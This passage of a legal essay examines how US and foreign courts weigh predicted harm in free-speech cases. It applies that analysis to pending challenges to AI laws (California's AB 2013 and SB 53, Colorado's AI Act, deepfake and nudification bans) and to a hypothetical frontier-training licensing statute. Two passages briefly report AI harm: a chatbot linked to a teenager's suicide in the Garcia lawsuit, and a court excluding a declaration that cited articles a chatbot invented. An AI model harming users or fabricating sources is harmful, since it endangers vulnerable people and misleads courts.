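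A federal AI law would be open to the novelty argument if it created a board that the President could not control, ordered state officials to inspect data centres, or gave regulatory power to private safety testers. A federal appeals court cited novelty in 2013 when it struck down a law that let Amtrak, which it considered a private company, help write rules for other railways, though the Supreme Court later set that ruling aside on other grounds. The argument is much weaker against an ordinary executive agency that licenses AI models, because Congress has given agencies licensing powers many times, even though the models would be new. Even a successful challenge might change little. In the 2010 case, the Court removed only the accounting board members' extra protection from dismissal and left the board in operation.

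## How courts weigh predicted harm without historical analogues

In most free-speech cases about new technology, courts use means-end scrutiny, which does not require a historical analogue. The Supreme Court abandoned this method for gun laws in *Bruen*. A legislature that regulates early can cite few injuries, so judges must decide how much proof of future harm to require.

How courts weigh predicted harm depends partly on the kind of law. A content-based law restricts speech because of its topic or message and normally faces strict scrutiny. A content-neutral law, such as a limit on noise, faces intermediate scrutiny, which means it must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

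### Cable television and the duty to show a real threat

In 1992 Congress required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations. Systems with more than 12 channels had to reserve up to a third of them. Cable companies competed with broadcasters for advertising, and after three years of hearings Congress predicted that, without the rule, they would drop many local stations, which would then decline or fail. About 40 percent of households had no cable and relied on broadcasts. The cable industry sued, because choosing which channels to carry is a form of speech.

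In *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1994), five Supreme Court justices applied intermediate scrutiny to a rule requiring cable operators to carry local broadcast stations, because the rule depended on how stations transmitted their programmes, not on what they broadcast. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four of them, said courts must give "substantial deference to the predictive judgments of Congress," since legislators often have to act before complete evidence exists. But he also required the government to show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural." To reconcile these requirements, he asked whether Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence.

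The Supreme Court had already deferred to forecasts in 1978, when it accepted a regulator's predictions about media ownership without complete factual support. But in 1994 the government's evidence was too thin, and the Court sent the case back for more fact-finding. A survey showed that about 20 percent of cable systems had dropped or refused at least one station, but nobody had shown that any of those stations went bankrupt or lost serious revenue as a result.

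Justice John Paul Stevens would have upheld the rule immediately. He thought no trial could reliably establish how cable companies would behave in the future, and that this uncertainty was a reason to let the rule operate and judge it by experience. He voted to send the case back only because otherwise no outcome would have had a majority.

The parties spent 18 months compiling tens of thousands of pages of evidence, and in 1997 the Supreme Court upheld the rule by five votes to four. The government could now show that cable systems had dropped 1,261 stations for at least a year, and dozens of broadcasters described bankruptcies, cutbacks or lost revenue. The cable companies also had good evidence. In the years without such a rule, 263 stations had opened and only 31 had closed, one of them because a tornado destroyed its transmitter.

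Kennedy conceded that this evidence could support the opposite conclusion. But he wrote that the Court had to decide whether Congress's prediction was reasonable, not whether it was correct, and that Congress need not "wait until the entire harm occurs." By the time of the ruling, the law's burden was also easier to measure, and about 94.5 percent of cable systems had not had to drop any programming. Nobody could have known that figure when Congress passed the law, so it gives some support to Stevens's argument for learning from experience.

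Dissenting in the Supreme Court's *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC*, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed that Congress's predictions deserve deference but thought the majority had neglected its duty to examine the government's aims carefully. She complained that the majority cited national totals of stations dropped by cable companies without asking how many stations remained in each local market, or whether anyone watched the dropped stations. The three justices who joined her had also sided with her in 1994, when she argued for strict scrutiny, and the additional evidence did not change any of their votes.

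### Security forecasts

The Court demanded less evidence when the predicted harm was terrorism. Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly give "material support," including training and expert advice, to a foreign group the government has designated as a terrorist organization. Some Americans wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) to use international law to settle disputes peacefully and to petition the United Nations. The government predicted that even this help would further terrorism, because it could free resources for violence or make the PKK look legitimate.

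In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the government in a challenge to a law against supporting foreign terrorist groups. Chief Justice Roberts applied a standard "more demanding" than intermediate scrutiny because whether the plaintiffs broke the law depended on what they said. The main evidence was a 1996 finding by Congress that any contribution to such a group facilitates its crimes, and a supporting affidavit from a State Department official. Roberts wrote that conclusions about security must often rest on "informed judgment rather than concrete evidence." The Court left open whether Congress could restrict independent advocacy or support for domestic groups.

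Justice Breyer, in dissent, read the same documents and found that they mostly concerned money and goods and did not explain how lessons in international law could help an attack. Roberts had suggested that the PKK might use peace talks to buy time. Breyer replied that the only evidence for this was a book the government had not mentioned, which apparently said only that the group had once suspended its armed struggle and later resumed it.

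Breyer was right that the evidence proved little. Roberts answered that requiring specific proof would be dangerous because the law was meant to prevent attacks. The concern is serious, but a government can raise it about any preventive law, so it does not help a judge tell a sound forecast from a weak one.

The standard in *Holder* was nominally stricter than the one in the cable case, yet the Court accepted a prediction backed by less evidence. A year later, in *Brown*, the Court struck down California's law on violent video games because the studies supporting it were inconclusive. The subject probably explains the difference better than the standard does, since judges consider themselves poorly equipped to assess foreign threats but are more confident about television and games.

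### TikTok and a harm that had not happened

In 2024 Congress passed a law that made it illegal to distribute or maintain the video app TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. The app had about 170 million American users. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), a week after hearing argument.

The government feared that China would use TikTok's data to track federal employees, blackmail people or spy on companies. It could show that TikTok collected a lot of data, including the names and photos in some users' contact lists, and that China's laws required ByteDance to assist its intelligence work. It also had evidence that China had spent years gathering data on Americans by other means. But the Court did not find that China had ever obtained American users' data through TikTok, and TikTok argued that China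 was unlikely to try because it had more effective sources.

The Court applied intermediate scrutiny and cited the cable cases and *Holder* on deference. It found the government's inference reasonable even if China had "not yet leveraged" its relationship with ByteDance. It also noted that the law allowed TikTok to continue under a new owner, and that officials had spent years trying to negotiate a less drastic solution.

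The opinion began with a warning about "new technologies with transformative capabilities." The justices repeated Felix Frankfurter's advice, from a 1944 opinion that discussed the airplane and radio, to take care not to "embarrass the future." They therefore kept the ruling narrow and said that a law aimed at any other company would need its own analysis. But caution about technology can favour either side. A cautious judge might defer to Congress because the danger is hard to assess, or protect a new medium because the value of the speech on it is hard to assess.

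Congress also passed the law to stop China from secretly manipulating what users saw. That purpose arguably concerned content, so it could have required strict scrutiny. The Court avoided the issue by concluding that Congress would have passed the law because of the data risk alone. A Harvard Law Review comment, *First Amendment — Freedom of Speech — Social Media — TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), calls this a loophole and argues that a content-based purpose should trigger strict scrutiny even when the government also has a content-neutral one. The criticism is persuasive because a government can usually find a neutral reason for a law it wants on other grounds.

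But strict scrutiny might not have changed the result, because the D.C. Circuit (2024) had assumed that it applied and still upheld the law. Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan preferred intermediate scrutiny, partly because the United States had long restricted foreign control of mass communications. He used this history to help choose the standard, but the government did not have to find an old law that closely matched the new one.

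### Proportionality in Canada and Europe

Courts in Canada and much of Europe use a related method called proportionality review. The Supreme Court of Canada set out its version in *R. v. Oakes* (1986). A government that limits a right must have a pressing and substantial aim. It must also show that the limit is rationally connected to the aim and impairs the right as little as reasonably possible. Finally, the judge asks whether the benefits are proportionate to the harm to the right. American intermediate scrutiny covers most of this but usually omits the last step. Breyer, who cast the fifth vote in the second cable case, came close to that step when he asked whether the law struck a "reasonable balance" between the speech it restricted and the speech it made possible.

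Canadian judges can also act on uncertain predictions. In *R. v. Butler* (1992), they upheld most of an obscenity law although a direct link between obscene material and harm to society was hard to prove. They thought it reasonable to presume that obscene images affect people's attitudes. California might have won its video game case if the U.S. Supreme Court had taken a similar approach.

The European Court of Human Rights applied proportionality to a new technology in *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008). The police had kept the DNA samples and profiles of an 11-year-old boy who was acquitted of attempted robbery and of a man whose harassment case was dropped. The law let them keep such material indefinitely, regardless of the person's age or the seriousness of the alleged offence. The judges accepted that a larger database had helped solve crimes, but ruled unanimously that the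 policy was disproportionate.

The judges relied partly on comparison with present-day laws instead of historical ones. Scotland kept the DNA of unconvicted people only if they were adults charged with violent or sexual offences, and then only for a limited time. The judges also took into account that advances in genetics might allow new intrusions on the privacy of people whose DNA the police held, which shows that a predicted harm can count against the government as well as for it.

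### Objections to weighing evidence

The most common objection is that judges lack the expertise to assess forecasts about markets, terrorism or software. In the cable cases, the Court replied that Congress is much better at gathering data, and that judges need only check whether a legislature's conclusion was reasonable. Both sides can also call experts and challenge each other's evidence. Judges need expertise in gun cases too, because they have to assess eighteenth-century law.

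That reply strengthens another objection, that this kind of review favours the government. Judges defer more when they trust their own assessment less. The government eventually won all three of these American disputes, and it usually won under the earlier two-step gun test. Defenders can point out that California lost in *Brown*, that Britain lost in *S. and Marper*, and that in 1994 the Court refused to accept Congress's prediction until it saw more evidence. Governments can lose, then, but deference in security cases may leave challengers with little chance.

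Evidence about security may also be secret. In the TikTok case, the government gave the courts classified material that the company's lawyers could not see. The Supreme Court relied only on the public record, and Justice Gorsuch approved, writing that the company needed an opportunity to show that the evidence was untrue. Excluding secret evidence protects the challenger, but a government whose best evidence is classified may lose a case it should win. A court may have similar trouble with an AI law if the only proof of a dangerous ability is in a company's confidential tests, or if publishing the proof would help people misuse that ability.

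Finally, critics of balancing say that judges' values still affect the result. No study can establish how many lost cable channels are worth one surviving local station, and Breyer's "reasonable balance" requires that kind of judgment. Proportionality review at least makes judges state the judgment openly, but supporters of the history test would rather they not make it at all.

Blocher defended the two-step test for gun laws before a Senate committee as a way to combine history with present-day evidence (*Written Testimony of Joseph Blocher*, 2022). His argument is strongest for new problems, because the second step lets judges consider present-day evidence when they have no historical analogue.

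### Whether this method is more consistent

These few prominent cases can't provide a rate of disagreement to compare with the gun rulings. In the TikTok case, all nine justices and all three appeals judges reached the same result, though they disagreed about the legal standard. In the cable case, judges on both the trial court and the Supreme Court split after seeing the same enormous record. Republican presidents had appointed all six justices in the *Holder* majority, and Democratic presidents had appointed all three dissenters. Each side of the final cable ruling included appointees of both parties.

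Judges weighing predicted harm still have some of the same choices as under the history test, such as how broadly to describe the harm. In the cable case, the government said that losing even a few stations would matter, while the companies said the law was justified only if the whole industry would otherwise fail. Each side chose the description that made its case easier to prove. The Court could check both descriptions against the findings Congress had written into the statute, and it rejected both. A judge interpreting a Bowie knife law from 1838 may have no such findings to consult.

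Judges also have discretion in choosing which standard of review to apply. The Cato Institute wrote before the TikTok ruling that challengers usually win under strict scrutiny, and that the Supreme Court had upheld only three laws under that standard in free-speech cases. How judges classify a law may therefore matter more than the evidence for it. They could treat a limit on the information an AI model may give its users as a restriction on content or as a neutral security measure, and they would demand more proof for the first.

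Under means-end scrutiny, a government needs some basis for its forecast of harm, but that basis need not be a historical analogue. In all three American cases, it included past events. Cable companies had already dropped stations, terrorist groups had diverted charitable money, and China had collected Americans' data. For an AI capability that has never caused harm, the government might have only test results and expert opinion. A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but judges would still have to decide how likely anyone is to use it that way.

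## Rulings on AI laws so far

No court has yet had to judge such a forecast in a case about an AI law. By early December 2026, courts had ruled on laws that restrict deceptive election videos, ban software that makes fake nude images, or require AI companies to publish information. Most of those rulings were preliminary, and none used the history test. Judges did compare AI with older things, such as product labels and political cartoons, but mainly to decide which standard of review to apply.

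### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. Anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, even for free, must post a "high-level summary" of the data used to train it. The summary covers 12 topics, including who owns the datasets, roughly how many data points they contain, and whether they include copyrighted work or personal information. The requirement applies to systems released as far back as January 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the law has no minimum company size and no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

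Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, three days before the law took effect. It argued that the law compels speech, takes trade secrets without compensation and is too vague to follow. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech because freedom of speech includes the freedom to stay silent. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sue. Both had posted summaries by the time *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) assessed the case in January.

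On March 4, federal trial judge Jesus Bernal denied a preliminary injunction in *X.AI v. Bonta*. He found that xAI had not described its trade secrets precisely enough to separate them from general knowledge in the field, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. On vagueness, he thought the 12 topics explained the phrase "high-level summary" well enough for now. He also noted that xAI called the word "dataset" undefined but used it with ease throughout its complaint.

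The speech claim was a closer call. Bernal wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood, according to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026).

### Central Hudson and Zauderer

A law that dictates what a company must say is content-based, so it normally faces strict scrutiny. Commercial speech, such as advertising, gets less protection, and the Supreme Court set out two lower standards for it in the 1980s.

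In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Court struck down New York's ban on advertising that encouraged people to use electricity. A government may restrict commercial speech that is lawful and not misleading only if the restriction directly advances a substantial government interest and is no more extensive than necessary. This test is a form of intermediate scrutiny.

*Zauderer* (1985) concerned a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. Ohio required him to add that they might still owe court costs, and the Court upheld that requirement. Under *Zauderer*, a government may require a disclosure that is purely factual and uncontroversial, as long as it reasonably relates to a substantial interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. According to *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026), most disclosure laws survive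 this test, so here too the outcome depends heavily on how a judge classifies the speech.

Bernal classified the training-data summaries as probably commercial speech, because they help people compare the AI models on the market. Someone with a medical question, for example, might want to know whether a model learned from medical data. xAI argued that California's real aim was to expose "biased" data and so influence what Grok says. Bernal replied that the passage xAI quoted about bias came from a labour federation that supported the bill, not a legislator, and that the statute doesn't mention bias.

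He then applied *Central Hudson* instead of *Zauderer*, although he was inclined to see the summaries as factual and uncontroversial. He reasoned that the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside rules on misleading advertisements. This is the least convincing part of the opinion, because in 2019 the Ninth Circuit, whose precedents bind Bernal, applied *Zauderer* to a safety warning about mobile phones that did not correct any misleading advertisement. His choice also lets xAI try to prove later that the summaries are of little use to consumers or that California demanded more than it needed.

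### The argument in the Ninth Circuit

xAI appealed, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026. The company wants strict scrutiny, and California wants the *Zauderer* test. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief in which that organization, which usually defends speakers against governments, supported relaxed review for laws that provide accurate information about commercial products. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) and 28 scholars and groups also filed a brief for California.

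Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, which is a question about the level of generality. If a state may require any fact that helps people compare products, it could demand almost anything a company knows, especially since the 12 topics in AB 2013 are only a minimum. But xAI's position is just as hard to limit. xAI would confine *Zauderer* to preventing deception in advertising or to speech that proposes a sale, and Sokhansanj points out that this could undermine ordinary financial, environmental and safety disclosures.

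Popular AI reported that the Ninth Circuit had not ruled by November 28. Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the appeal ends. The appeal concerns only the preliminary injunction, so the Ninth Circuit could decide it narrowly. But a broad ruling on the speech claim would bind every federal trial court in nine states, including California, where many of the largest AI companies have their headquarters.

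### Product facts and contested judgments

The Ninth Circuit has several precedents on compelled disclosure, so its judges can compare AB 2013 with recent laws whose purposes and effects are well documented.

| Year | What companies had to disclose | Ninth Circuit's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | That carrying a phone in a pocket may exceed federal radiation guidelines | Allowed |
| 2022 | A cancer warning for acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods | Blocked |
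| 2023 | A cancer warning for glyphosate, a weedkiller | Blocked |
| 2024 | How social media companies handle hate speech, misinformation and similar content | Blocked |
| 2024 | The risks that online services pose to children | Blocked |
| 2026 | Greenhouse gases from a company's own operations and the energy it buys | Allowed |
| 2026 | Greenhouse gases from a company's suppliers and customers | Blocked |
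| 2026 | A company's financial risks from climate change | Blocked |

In the phone case, the judges accepted that scientists disagree about whether phone radiation is dangerous, but said the warning did not make shops take sides in a heated political controversy. In the two cancer cases, scientific disagreement was enough to make a warning controversial. Scientific disagreement alone does not easily explain why the rulings differ. One difference is that the phone warning referred to an official federal guideline, whose existence nobody disputed, while the cancer warnings implied a conclusion that many experts rejected.

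The content-moderation case, *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), involved another of Musk's companies, the owner of the social network X. Midpage's *X Corp. v. Bonta* reports that the Ninth Circuit classified the required reports as non-commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny. The panel suggested that a state could make a company publish its existing policies. California had gone further by choosing politically charged categories and requiring companies to explain how they handled each one.

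Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that courts may be separating disclosures that explain how a product works from those that imply it is harmful. The phone warning doesn't fit, since it implied a possible harm and survived. The climate ruling of November 9, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place*, 2026) doesn't fit well either, because a large emissions figure can embarrass a company. A distinction between facts and judgments explains the results better. A company can measure the fuel it burns, but it has to estimate its customers' emissions and predict how climate change will affect its business.

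By that standard, AB 2013 is fairly safe. Most of its topics concern facts the developer already has, such as when it collected the data and whether it paid for them. xAI's better argument would be to compare its summary with the content-moderation reports, because people disagree about bias in training data, although AB 2013 doesn't require developers to say anything about bias.

### Safety reports under SB 53 and the RAISE Act

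The same precedents are more threatening to laws about dangerous AI. California's SB 53 took effect on the same day as AB 2013. It applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, which it defines by the computing power used to train them. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, such as the risk that a model helps someone kill more than 50 people with a biological weapon. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties.

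The safety framework is the easiest part to defend because it is a document the developer writes in its own words, much like the existing policies that the *X Corp.* panel thought a state could require. An incident report also consists mainly of facts.

The risk assessments are more vulnerable to legal challenge. They require predictions, as the climate-risk reports do, and an opinion about harm, as the reports on children do. Experts also disagree about these risks, as they did about acrylamide. California can reply that a developer assesses its own product by its own methods, and that SB 53 does not require it to accept any view about how likely a catastrophe is. The state can also argue that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, which would help even under strict scrutiny. The hardest part would be proving that publishing a summary prevents those deaths.

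Confidential reporting would solve only part of this problem. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, and Sokhansanj thinks such provisions reduce the risk of a claim that the state has taken their property. But the Ninth Circuit treated the reports on risks to children as compelled speech even though they were confidential documents for the state.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that a broad ruling for xAI could undo SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315. The article's assessments are less alarming than its title. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer who worked on Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's brief supporting California, thinks the courts will probably side with the state. He is more worried that companies will repeatedly seek injunctions, which could keep information from the public while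 models become more capable.

### What drafters can do

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, to tie each disclosure to a product and its users, and not to make companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. A law could require a developer to publish which tests a model underwent, who ran them and the scores. That is easier to defend than requiring the developer to say whether the model is safe.

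The xAI litigation suggests further precautions. If a statute specifies how much detail it requires, companies have fewer arguments about vagueness or trade secrets. A law that covers only future models is safer than one like AB 2013 that reaches back several years, because a developer can't claim to have expected secrecy under rules it already knew. Legislators can also state the law's purpose in its text. Bernal disregarded the labour federation's comments about bias, but another judge might have treated them as evidence of California's purpose, particularly if the statute didn't state one.

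Putting the riskiest requirements in separate provisions also helps. When the Ninth Circuit ruled against the content-moderation reports, it told the trial court to consider whether the rest of the statute could stand without them. In the climate case, the requirement to report direct emissions survived, but the same statute's requirement to report suppliers' emissions did not.

The drawback of this advice is that the law easiest to defend in court may omit what the public most needs to know. Most people need someone to explain how much danger a list of test scores indicates, and the developer often knows more about that than anyone else. A legislature could get an explanation without compelling the developer to give one by paying independent experts to interpret the scores, since the First Amendment does not stop a government from publishing its own opinion.

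### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 regulated "high-risk" systems that help make decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. It required developers to disclose information and take steps to reduce discrimination. On April 9, 2026, xAI challenged the law in *X.AI v. Weiser*, arguing that an AI model is protected expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026).

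Two weeks later, the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026) called this the federal government's first direct involvement in a suit against a state AI law. The department argued that Colorado's law violated the guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups defined by traits such as race and sex, but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity.

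The department's theory doesn't depend on whether the technology is new. Since 1971, federal employment law has let workers challenge hiring tests that disproportionately exclude one race without a good business reason. A ruling that states may not require AI companies to avoid such effects could therefore cast doubt on much older laws. The objection to the diversity exemption is narrower and stronger, because it concerns intentional unequal treatment, which courts review strictly.

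No judge has ruled on either argument. On April 27 a magistrate judge suspended enforcement of Colorado's AI law until after a decision on xAI's planned request for an injunction. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that Colorado's attorney general had joined the request to put the case on hold. The order is therefore not evidence that the law was likely to fail.

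The legislature then repealed the act, the first comprehensive state law on AI discrimination, before any court had decided what to compare it with. SB 26-189 replaced it on May 14, with compliance due from January 1, 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new version as focusing less on the technology and more on the outcomes it produces. Enforcement was still suspended in October, when Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the attorney general was about to hold a hearing on detailed rules. Courts usually dismiss challenges to laws that no longer exist, so xAI would have to show that its objections also apply to the replacement.

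### Election deepfakes

Laws on political deepfakes (realistic fake recordings of real people) have done worse in court. In July 2024, Christopher Kohls posted a parody campaign advertisement in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her qualifications. California soon passed AB 2839, which let people sue those who knowingly spread materially deceptive content about candidates near an election, and AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label such content.

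In *Kohls v. Bonta*, federal trial judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024. He compared online videos and posts to earlier newspaper advertisements and political cartoons, and applied strict scrutiny. He thought people could answer a misleading video with more speech, and that defamation and fraud law already covered the worst cases. The statute allowed labelled parody, but the label had to be as large as the biggest text in the video, and on Kohls's video it would have filled the screen. Mendez found the label requirement too burdensome even under the lenient standard for compelled disclosures.

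Mendez was right about the label, but the comparison with cartoons leaves out that a good deepfake persuades people because it looks like a recording. Nobody mistakes a cartoon for one. A deepfake that someone passes off as real is more like a forged letter, while one presented openly as a joke is more like a cartoon. AB 2839 covered both kinds, so Mendez had good reason to find it too broad.

In August 2025 he also ruled against AB 2655 because it conflicted with Section 230, a federal statute that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. That ruling didn't require an analogy for AI. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026) filed a brief in the litigation in March 2026, when it was before the Ninth Circuit.

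Kohls also challenged a Minnesota deepfake law, but a judge denied his request for a preliminary injunction in January 2025. She thought the law did not cover his videos because he labelled them as parody, and that his co-plaintiff, a state legislator, had waited too long to sue. She also excluded a declaration by the state's expert on misinformation because it cited articles that a chatbot had invented.

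### Chatbots, editors and video games

These cases involved people who used AI to express their own views. It is less clear whether the First Amendment protects words that a chatbot generates and no person has read beforehand. A federal judge in Florida considered this question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a wrongful-death suit rather than a challenge to a statute. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. She sued the company that ran the chatbot for negligence and for designing a defective product.

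The company argued that the chatbot's words were speech, like the dialogue in video games, which the Supreme Court protected in *Brown*. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to hold at that early stage that the output was speech. She wrote that the company had compared chatbots with protected media without explaining how they were alike. She was asking the defendant for the same relevant similarity that *Bruen* requires the government to show. She let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, so the issue remained open. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court had ruled on it.

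The company could have answered her more fully. People write a video game's dialogue in advance, and a developer also shapes a chatbot's replies through training and instructions, but the developer does not choose or know the particular words. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case on content moderation laws, is relevant here. The majority compared a social network's choices about which posts to show with a newspaper's editorial judgment, which the First Amendment protects. In a concurrence, Justice Barrett asked whether the First Amendment would still protect those choices if a company left them to an AI system and no human made the decisions.

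The comparison between developers and editors is strongest for a rule the developer adopts deliberately, such as an instruction that a chatbot must not insult religions. It is weakest for a reply the developer neither wanted nor foresaw. Even then, a law that forbids the reply could violate the rights of the person who asked for it. A judge who accepts this point doesn't need to decide whether a chatbot can speak.

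### Computer code as speech

xAI's argument in Colorado was about the model itself, and it resembles older claims about software. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, wanted to publish an encryption program. In 1996 a trial judge held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. She compared it with other languages and with a player-piano roll, which is a way of writing music even though it also operates a machine.

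A Ninth Circuit panel agreed in 1999 by two votes to one, reasoning that programmers use source code to communicate ideas. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case with more judges, but the government relaxed its export rules and the rehearing never took place. The Sixth Circuit held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, and compared it to a musical score.

Governments could still regulate code that was protected as speech. In 2001 the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech, but compared its function to that of a skeleton key and applied intermediate scrutiny because the order targeted that function. A judge can be right to compare code to either a language or a key, since a program works as both.

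In 2013, the State Department told the company Defense Distributed to take its files for 3D-printing guns off the internet, again under export rules. The Fifth Circuit refused to block the order in 2016. Two judges relied on the danger to national security if the files spread and did not decide whether the files were speech. The third thought the order was an unconstitutional restraint on publication.

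For AI, much depends on what a government restricts. A research paper that explains how to train a model is plainly speech. Model weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model responds, are less like Bernstein's program, because people can't learn ideas by reading them as programmers can with source code. They are more like the DVD program, because they are valuable mostly for what they do. But unlike a skeleton key, a model can produce essays and arguments, so a judge might still see the weights as a tool for making speech, like a printing press. The comparison with a key would fit a rule aimed at a model's ability to break into computers much better than a rule about its political answers.

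### Limits on what a model can do

The closest law so far to a capability limit is Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, software that adds realistic intimate body parts to a picture of a person. It restricts the tool itself, unlike a law against sharing such pictures. The ban took effect on August 1, 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. ABC News' *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology* (2026) described it as the first state law of its kind.

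xAI sued five days before the law took effect, calling it a content-based restriction that covers too much lawful speech. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), which had no sympathy for such apps, also considered the law too broad. A narrower law could require proof that the person in the picture was real and had not consented, which would make it easier to compare with existing laws on privacy and sexual exploitation.

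The court did not address that question. It denied an emergency order in July and a preliminary injunction on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed before suing. According to AI Challenge Watch's case-tracking page, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge also found no irreparable harm and did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. xAI has appealed.

No reported ruling has decided whether a government may limit a frontier model's dangerous abilities, such as helping to design a virus or attack a power grid. One reason is that legislatures have passed few such limits. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature approved in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that rule and kept the disclosure duties. The TikTok ruling is the closest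 Supreme Court precedent for acting on a danger that has not yet caused harm, but it concerned who owned an app rather than what the app could do.

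## A worked example: licensing frontier AI training

Some proposals before Congress would set limits of this kind. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a federal law that would let the government block risky training. He would also require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable." *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

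The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes further. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would permanently ban systems that outperform people in most domains or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. It would also pause work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and rules. After that, companies that build or sell such systems would need a federal charter. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, but Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027.

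### The hypothetical statute

A simpler statute built from such proposals is easier to compare with past laws. Suppose Congress requires a federal agency's approval before anyone trains an AI model using more than 10²⁶ operations, or one that the developer expects could help a non-expert make a biological weapon. The agency has 90 days to decide and may refuse only if it finds a substantial risk that the model will kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The developer may appeal to a court.

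The computing threshold matches one in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that would make developers submit the most powerful models for federal testing, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The harm figures come from a draft bill that Anthropic offered to lawmakers. That draft, however, would let the government block a model's release only if the danger were imminent, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026).

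A common estimate of the computation used in training is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (pieces of text) it learns from. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, so its developer would need approval. Training it on 16 trillion tokens takes about 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so the developer would not need approval, although the two models would be almost equally capable.

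A challenger would most likely argue under the First Amendment that a model is expression or a tool for producing it. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on ink and paper that only a few large newspapers had to pay. A developer could compare computing power to ink and paper and point out that the threshold also affects only a few large companies. The government could cite a 1986 case in which the Court let New York close a bookshop where customers paid for sex, because the law targeted conduct unrelated to books.

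This example applies the history test to the statute only as an illustration, because courts would not use that test in a free-speech case. It still compares how and why laws burden a right, but the right is the freedom to create and share software rather than the right to armed self-defence.

### Five possible analogues

| Past law | How it burdened people | Why | Date | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
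| Steamboat boiler inspection | Owners needed an inspection and a licence to carry passengers or goods | To prevent deadly accidents | 1838 and 1852 | Inspectors examined finished boats |
| Atomic Energy Acts | Government monopoly at first, then permits to build and run reactors | To control weapons material and prevent accidents | 1946 and 1954 | The government already owned the technology and the fuel |
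| Drug approval | Makers had to prove a drug safe and effective before selling it | To protect patients | 1962 | Chemists could still invent drugs freely |
| English press licensing | Printers needed approval for each book | To suppress sedition and heresy | 1662 to 1695, with earlier versions | Licensers judged opinions |
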